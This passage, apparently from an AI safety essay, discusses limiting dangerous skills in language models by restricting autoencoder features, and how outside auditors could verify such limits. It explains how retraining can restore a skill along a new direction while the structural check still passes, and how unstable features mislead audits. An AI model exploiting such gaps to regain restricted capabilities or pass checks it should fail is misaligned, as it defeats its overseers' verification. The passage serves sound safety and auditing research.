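however long training continues. But training could rebuild the skill along another direction, and the check would still pass. The limit would remain valid in the sense that the structure was still closed, though the skill had returned. If the developer had instead changed the parameters once, as CRISP does, further training could reverse even the structural change.

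A developer could respond by defining the limit as a procedure that searches for the units again after each round of training and restricts whatever it finds. This is a better native bound than a fixed list of features, but it depends on a test that still detects the skill after training has moved it. People therefore have to maintain the test as well as the list.

### What an outside auditor could read

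Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify a safety property, such as the model never lying. Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes a model can be decomposed into features in only one way. An auditor who trained a new autoencoder on a restricted model might not find the feature that the developer claimed to have closed. Its absence could mean that the restriction had worked or that the new autoencoder had divided the activity differently.

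The auditor could use the developer's autoencoder instead, but that autoencoder might have missed part of the dangerous skill or merged it with something harmless. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks when people rely on individual features. An auditor could require the developer to use features that reappear across several seeds, then confirm them with an independently trained autoencoder.

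Clear descriptions of the features are not enough. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well. But few of the features were stable across seeds, so checking stability revealed a failure that would have been missed by looking only at the descriptions.

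An auditor who has the parameters and the list of restricted directions can calculate whether a native bound is in place exactly as the developer described it, but there is no comparable calculation for a subject limit such as "the model knows no virology". A virologist can, however, question a model without access to its parameters, and can understand the answers without learning what a direction represents. An auditor of a native bound also needs to question the model, because correctly restricting a direction doesn't show that the model can no longer help someone make a weapon.
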